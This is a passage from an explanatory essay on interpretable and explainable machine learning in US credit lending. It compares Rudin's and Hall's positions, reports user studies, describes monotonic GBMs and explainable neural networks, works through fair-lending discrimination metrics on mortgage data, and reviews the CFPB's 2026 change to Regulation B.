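Rudin reaches a conclusion similar to the fourth guideline more directly. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

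This argument assumes that an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. That is true of surrogate trees and LIME, but an exactly computed Shapley value doesn't imitate anything. Rudin would call such a value a summary of the predictions, and she separately objects that summaries can omit too much to be useful. In the earlier example with two features, A's Shapley value was 0.35, but the prediction fell by 0.40 when A was unknown. Both numbers are correct, but someone who has only the first can't work out the second.

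Rudin also denies that replacing black boxes usually reduces accuracy, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readers can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object. Using fewer inputs also makes mistakes like the one Rodríguez found less likely. If clerks mistyped 1 percent of answers at random, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers would contain at least one error.

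Rudin suggests a rule forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that they would at least have to try building one.

Hall and Rudin agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and in 2021 Hall and his co-authors cited Rudin's view that black boxes are probably no more accurate on the kind of data lenders use. But Rudin thinks an interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation, whereas Hall and his colleagues would add post-hoc explanations and ask whether the two together might be better than either alone.

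Their example is the small decision tree described earlier, which predicts credit card defaults with an AUC of 0.74. Adding Shapley values to its flow chart gives a lender a ranking of features from which to choose a few principal reasons for a decision. But the tree already describes the decision completely, and the Shapley values are a second account that can emphasise different features.

Whether the second account is needed depends on the model. Rudin places models with only monotonicity constraints at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from full transparency. A constrained GBM still needs post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection about omissions applies to it too. The single tree avoids this problem but ranks customers less accurately than Hall's constrained GBM. Rudin would probably blame how the tree was built, since standard algorithms choose one question at a time and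 can miss a better tree of the same size.

### Whether people understand interpretable models

Both positions assume that people can use a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was linear and used either two or eight features. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

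In the first experiment, participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box, though they would have done better by following them. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave much the same results.

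The researchers suspected information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Showing people a model may therefore work better if they first form their own view of the case.

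The experiments are also relevant to the guidelines' remark about trust, because in this setting at least, any increase in trust was small and had little effect on what people did. In the first experiment, participants with the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than participants with the eight-feature black box reported in theirs. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the first group did not rely on their model any more than the second. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

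These results are evidence against the assumption that readable models help people catch errors. They are less informative about appeals, because the participants were lay people pricing strangers' apartments for a flat fee, while a refused applicant knows the facts of their own case and has a strong motive to check them. But the eight-feature model was hard to follow when its coefficients were visible, and Hall's credit model has 23 features and no simple coefficients.

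By 2021 Hall and his co-authors acknowledged the problem, with references to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues among others. They wrote that only advanced technical staff are likely to understand constrained GBMs and explainable neural networks, whereas business and legal staff could probably read a small optimised decision tree or a list of rules. They also cited regulatory commentary that more than four reasons for a refusal may not be meaningful to a consumer. So the models that Hall and colleagues called interpretable in 2019 are interpretable to very different groups of people, and applicants may not be in any of those groups.

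### Hall's later views

Hall's later work sets a higher standard for interpretation. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), a book he wrote with James Curtis and Parul Pandey, treats an explanation as a detailed description of a complex process, and an interpretation as something that puts the result in context and draws on a person's background knowledge. According to the sixth chapter, *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost*, interpretation is "rarely achieved by technical approaches alone." The book mostly calls readable models "explainable", while the 2019 guidelines called them "interpretable".

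The second chapter, *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, again advises combining methods. Hall and his co-authors maintain that using explainable models with post-hoc explanation can overcome many of the pitfalls of post-hoc explanation. They also discuss ways for people to get wrong decisions corrected. Hall raised this concern again in Fiddler AI's interview *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, where he recommended giving users both explanations and a means of appeal, and keeping oversight of models separate from the technology side of a company.

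The second chapter closes with the algorithm that adjusted A-level grades, which decide university admission, after the British government cancelled school exams in 2020. Hall and his co-authors describe it as an explainable, highly documented model that made unaccountable decisions. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *The UK School Algorithm Debacle* (2020), it limited pupils to the best results their schools had achieved in the past, so strong pupils in deprived areas lost university places. The law firm notes that the algorithm worked as its designers intended. The pupils' grades improved only when the government relented and let them keep the higher of the algorithm's grade and their school's own assessment.

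## Constrained models and tests for discrimination

Hall and colleagues advise against making explanations the main test for discrimination. One reason is that an explanation shows how a lending model uses inputs such as income or late payments, but US lenders may not give a model the applicant's race, so the explanation usually can't show how the model uses race. A model without race can still put one group at a disadvantage through features, such as income, that differ between groups. Hall and colleagues also warn that explanations may fail to reveal discrimination even when a model does contain race or sex. They recommend measuring outcomes for each group first and using explanations afterwards, for example to find the features that lower women's scores most.

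*Comment for 1002.6*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the ECOA rules, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In *disparate treatment*, a lender treats applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. In *disparate impact*, a neutral rule places a disproportionate burden on a protected group. The tests in Hall's papers are mostly for disparate impact.

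### The four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 60 percent of women and 80 percent of men, the AIR is 0.75. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats an AIR below 0.8 as initial evidence of discrimination in hiring if the difference is statistically significant, and the employer must then rebut it. Enforcement agencies use this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, and analysts have also applied it to lending.

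Hall and colleagues applied the rule to a GBM with monotonicity constraints, trained on the Taiwanese credit card data. Women had an AIR of 0.8869, so the model passed. They also compared false omission rates, meaning the share of customers predicted to repay who then defaulted. The women's rate was 0.7866 times the men's. They infer that men may be getting credit they can't repay, possibly at women's expense, and suggest raising the cutoff slightly.

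The second figure could arise even if women and men faced the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a risk below 20 percent, and its estimates are accurate. If most women have a risk near 8 percent and most men near 10 percent, the ratio is about 0.8. It also matters little that 0.7866 is just under four-fifths. Hall and colleagues point out that this threshold applies to the AIR and is often irrelevant to other measures in US compliance and litigation. Still, the two figures show that a model can pass one test while another reveals a difference worth investigating.

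### How a monotonic GBM rejects splits

These tests compare averages, so they can miss unequal treatment of individuals. An unconstrained model may score two applicants very differently because of a small difference in their records. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend combining group tests with constrained models. Gill and colleagues did this in 2020 with a monotonic GBM and an explainable neural network (XNN).

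When an ordinary GBM grows a tree, the software tries many possible splits and keeps the one that reduces the error most. A monotonic GBM also rejects splits that violate a constraint. Suppose the debt ratio has a positive constraint, meaning that the score cannot fall as the ratio rises. For a split at 40 percent, the software adds one weight to the scores of borrowers below 40 percent and another to the scores of those above. If the weights were 0.5 below and 0.1 above, the software would discard the split, however much it reduced the error.

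If the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, the split is allowed, and their midpoint of 0.3 limits the weights further down the tree. Later splits on the debt ratio must produce weights below 0.3 on the low-debt side and of at least 0.3 on the high-debt side, or they could reverse the order set by the first split. Since no tree's output can fall as debt rises, the sum of all the trees cannot fall either.

The constraint can also suppress a real pattern, such as a feature that raises risk for some borrowers and lowers it for others. Gill and colleagues warn that the suppressed pattern may then reappear in an unconstrained feature. In their mortgage model, they constrained the debt ratio, income, a marker for the loan's term, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the property's value), but not the property value itself. Predictions rose with property value on average, but fell or fluctuated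 for some borrowers with low scores. Gill and colleagues list a suppressed pattern reappearing in property value as one possible cause, along with overfitting and interactions between features.

Monotonicity also doesn't fully solve the problem of similar applicants getting very different scores. It doesn't limit the size of a feature's effect, so a borrower with a debt ratio of 41 percent can still score much worse than one with 39 percent.

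### How an XNN combines subnetworks

An XNN combines its subnetworks as follows:

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\mu_0+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma_k\,n_k\!\left(\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\beta_{k,j}x_j\right)$$

The inner sum uses the weights $\beta_{k,j}$ to combine the $J$ inputs into a single number. The subnetwork $n_k$ turns this number into another, so an analyst can plot the subnetwork as a curve. The model multiplies each subnetwork's output by $\gamma_k$, then adds the $K$ results and a constant, $\mu_0$. A penalty during training pushes many of the weights towards zero, so that ideally each curve depends on only a few inputs.

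In the mortgage model, one subnetwork depended almost entirely on income. Another combined the loan-to-value ratio, the length of any introductory interest rate and a marker for loans without one. Seven of the ten subnetworks had substantial weights, so a reader would need to combine seven curves to follow a prediction. Gill and colleagues also found XNNs highly sensitive to their starting weights and to the number of rows processed at a time, so two training runs on the same data might produce different curves.

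### Accuracy on simulated and real data

Gill and colleagues first tried the models on 100,000 simulated cases, based on a formula by the statistician Jerome Friedman:

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5$$

They divided the coefficients by five, added three more features and random noise, and converted the result to a yes-or-no outcome. The XNN recovered parts of the formula. One subnetwork's curve had the U shape of the squared term, and another subnetwork gave $x_4$ about twice the weight of $x_5$, though it also included all the other inputs.

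They then used a random sample of US mortgages from 2018, with 160,338 loans for training and 39,662 for testing. The models used ten inputs to predict whether a loan was *high-priced*, meaning that its annual percentage rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. The table gives each model's AUC on the test data.

| Model | Simulated data | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
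| Ordinary GBM | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Monotonic GBM | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| XNN | 0.851 | 0.868 |

On the mortgage data, the constraints lowered the GBM's AUC by 0.014 and the neural network's by 0.003. Gill and colleagues regard these losses as small compared with the benefit of a model that people can inspect and correct. The results support this view for these two datasets, especially for the XNN.

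The gap between the trees and the networks is larger and harder to explain. Gill and colleagues attribute it partly to data preparation. To compare all four models on equal terms, they converted categories and missing values to numbers, which a GBM does not need, and they believe this handicapped the trees. But they report that GBMs trained on the unconverted data repeatedly reached an AUC of about 0.81, which is below the 0.828 in the table and so doesn't support their explanation. They also suggest that rigid constraints may have held back the monotonic GBM, but the unconstrained GBM was well behind the networks too.

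AUC is more informative here than accuracy. The published error rates imply that about one loan in ten was high-priced, so a rule that never predicted a high price would be right about 90 percent of the time. None of the four models was that accurate at its chosen cutoff.

### Results by race and sex

For the discrimination tests, Gill and colleagues counted a predicted probability of 20 percent or less as the favourable outcome. Let $P_p$ and $P_c$ be the shares of the protected and comparison groups that receive this outcome, $m_p$ and $m_c$ the groups' average predictions, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the predictions. The three main measures are then the AIR, the marginal effect (ME) and the standardized mean difference (SMD):

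$$\text{AIR}=\frac{P_p}{P_c},\qquad \text{ME}=100\,(P_c-P_p),\qquad \text{SMD}=\frac{m_p-m_c}{\sigma}$$

The SMD needs no cutoff, and its usual benchmarks are 0.2 for a small difference, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. Gill and colleagues also compared false positive rates, meaning the share of borrowers without a high-priced loan for whom the model wrongly predicted one.

| Groups compared | Model | AIR | ME (points) | SMD | False positive rates |
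|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Monotonic GBM | 0.776 | 18.3 | 0.628 | 0.315 and 0.150 |
| Black and white | XNN | 0.743 | 21.4 | 0.621 | 0.295 and 0.120 |
| Women and men | Monotonic GBM | 0.948 | 4.1 | 0.084 | 0.208 and 0.182 |
| Women and men | XNN | 0.955 | 3.6 | 0.105 | 0.158 and 0.131 |

The AIR and the marginal effect together determine the underlying rates. For the monotonic GBM, the Black rate is 0.776 times the white rate and 18.3 points below it. The white rate is therefore 18.3 / (1 − 0.776), or about 82 percent, and the Black rate is about 63 percent. The same calculation for the XNN gives 83 and 62 percent. Both models fail the four-fifths rule, and Gill and colleagues write that such results would normally call for further review.

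The difference looks larger when measured by high-price predictions. The monotonic GBM predicted a high price for about 37 percent of Black borrowers, about twice the 18 percent for white borrowers.

The false positive rates make it difficult to say which model is fairer. Among 1,000 Black borrowers without high-priced loans, the monotonic GBM would wrongly flag 315 and the XNN 295. Among 1,000 white borrowers without such loans, the GBM would wrongly flag 150 and the XNN 120. The XNN makes fewer mistakes about both groups, but it improves more for white borrowers, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from 2.10 to 2.45. A lender that looked only at this ratio would choose the GBM, even though it wrongly flags more Black borrowers. Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern in the simulated data and call the choice a policy question.

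Women's AIRs of about 0.95 are well above the threshold and, the authors think, unlikely to prompt a review on their own. The XNN is slightly better for women by AIR and marginal effect, but slightly worse by SMD and the ratio of false positives.

### Limits of the experiment

Gill and colleagues ran these tests only on the constrained models, because the unconstrained ones showed no convincing advantage in accuracy and were harder to interpret. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether the constraints made the disparities larger or smaller. They also didn't test whether constraints lead to more equal treatment of similar borrowers, which was the reason for combining the two techniques.

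The data also include only loans that lenders granted, so the results don't measure discrimination in refusals, the decisions that adverse action notices mainly concern.

The models predict the prices lenders charged, which may have been discriminatory. If a lender overcharged a Black borrower, predicting the high price counts as correct, so the false positive rates could understate the harm to Black borrowers.

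### Searching for less discriminatory models

The workflow found disparities but did not remove them. Gill and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. The traditional one is to try different features, settings and algorithms, and choose a model with smaller disparities. Newer methods change the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. Some of these use information about race or sex, which could itself be disparate treatment. Gill and colleagues expect regulators to be more willing to accept methods that don't use this information, as well as changes to a model's settings.

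Hall and his coauthors note that many different models often predict about equally well, so a lender can use fast computers to train a large number of them and look for one that is both accurate and less discriminatory. The lender should also keep testing the model once it is in use, because its effects can change over time.

In 2021 Hall, Schmidt and their co-authors gave an example of such a search in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate models, found several that had less disparate impact than an example lending model and predicted equally well. None used protected characteristics as inputs. Explanations can speed up the search by identifying features worth removing because they add little accuracy but contribute a lot to the disparity. Schmidt and three colleagues had a provisional US patent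 on technology used in the example.

A search through many models will also find some that look less discriminatory by luck. With 2,608 Black borrowers in the mortgage test data, the AIR has a standard error of about 0.01, so small differences between models may be due to chance. A lender should check the chosen model on loans not used in the search.

Hall and his co-authors observe that researchers have concentrated on balancing error rates, while US courts and regulators have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes. Guiding the search by error rates alone can widen those differences. In the mortgage results, for example, the XNN has the lower false positive rate for Black borrowers but also the lower AIR.

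Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity, so they would have to estimate it before running these tests.

### US law in late 2026

When Gill and colleagues wrote, lenders had a legal reason to search for models with less disparate impact. In their account, whether a disparate impact was lawful depended on whether changing the model could reduce it while keeping similar accuracy. Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, had recognised claims of disparate impact since 1977.

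The CFPB has since removed that recognition. In its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026, the agency concludes that the ECOA does not authorise such claims. It argues that the act contains no language about the effects of a lender's practices, and that the earlier regulation relied on legislative history. Under the revised official commentary, neutral criteria violate the act only if they serve as stand-ins for a protected characteristic and the lender intends to advantage or disadvantage people because of it. The change took effect on 21 July.

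Disparate impact still matters for mortgages because, as the CFPB acknowledges, the Supreme Court in 2015 allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act. According to KPMG (2026), the agency notes that state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. The legal case for the 2020 mortgage tests is therefore largely intact, but credit card lenders now have less reason under federal law to run such tests.

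Two of Schmidt's employers at the time of the 2021 review, BLDS and SolasAI, are among the organisations suing to overturn the rule. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. They also allege that lenders have reduced or ended their demand for the two firms' services. The firms have a financial interest in the case, but if this allegation is true, much of the demand for discrimination testing depended on the law. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027.

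The new commentary may also complicate the search for less discriminatory models because it forbids using proxies to favor or disadvantage a group. A lender that drops a feature because it predicts poorly seems safe, but one that chooses features specifically to raise Black applicants' approval rates might have to show that it followed this rule.

Lenders must still give refused applicants reasons. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists notices of adverse action among the subjects of Regulation B, and the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version effective from 21 July, keeps its section on notifications. Hall and his co-authors explained in their 2021 review that the regulation offers two example methods but does not prescribe a mathematical technique. Both methods identify the features on which an applicant scored furthest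 below an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results, and Hall and his co-authors considered good Shapley values broadly compatible with this.

The legal case is thus stronger for the workflow's explanations than for its discrimination tests. The workflow's documentation and independent checks serve a separate purpose, managing model risk, which is the subject of SR 11-7. Banks need them to catch costly errors whatever the courts decide about disparate impact.
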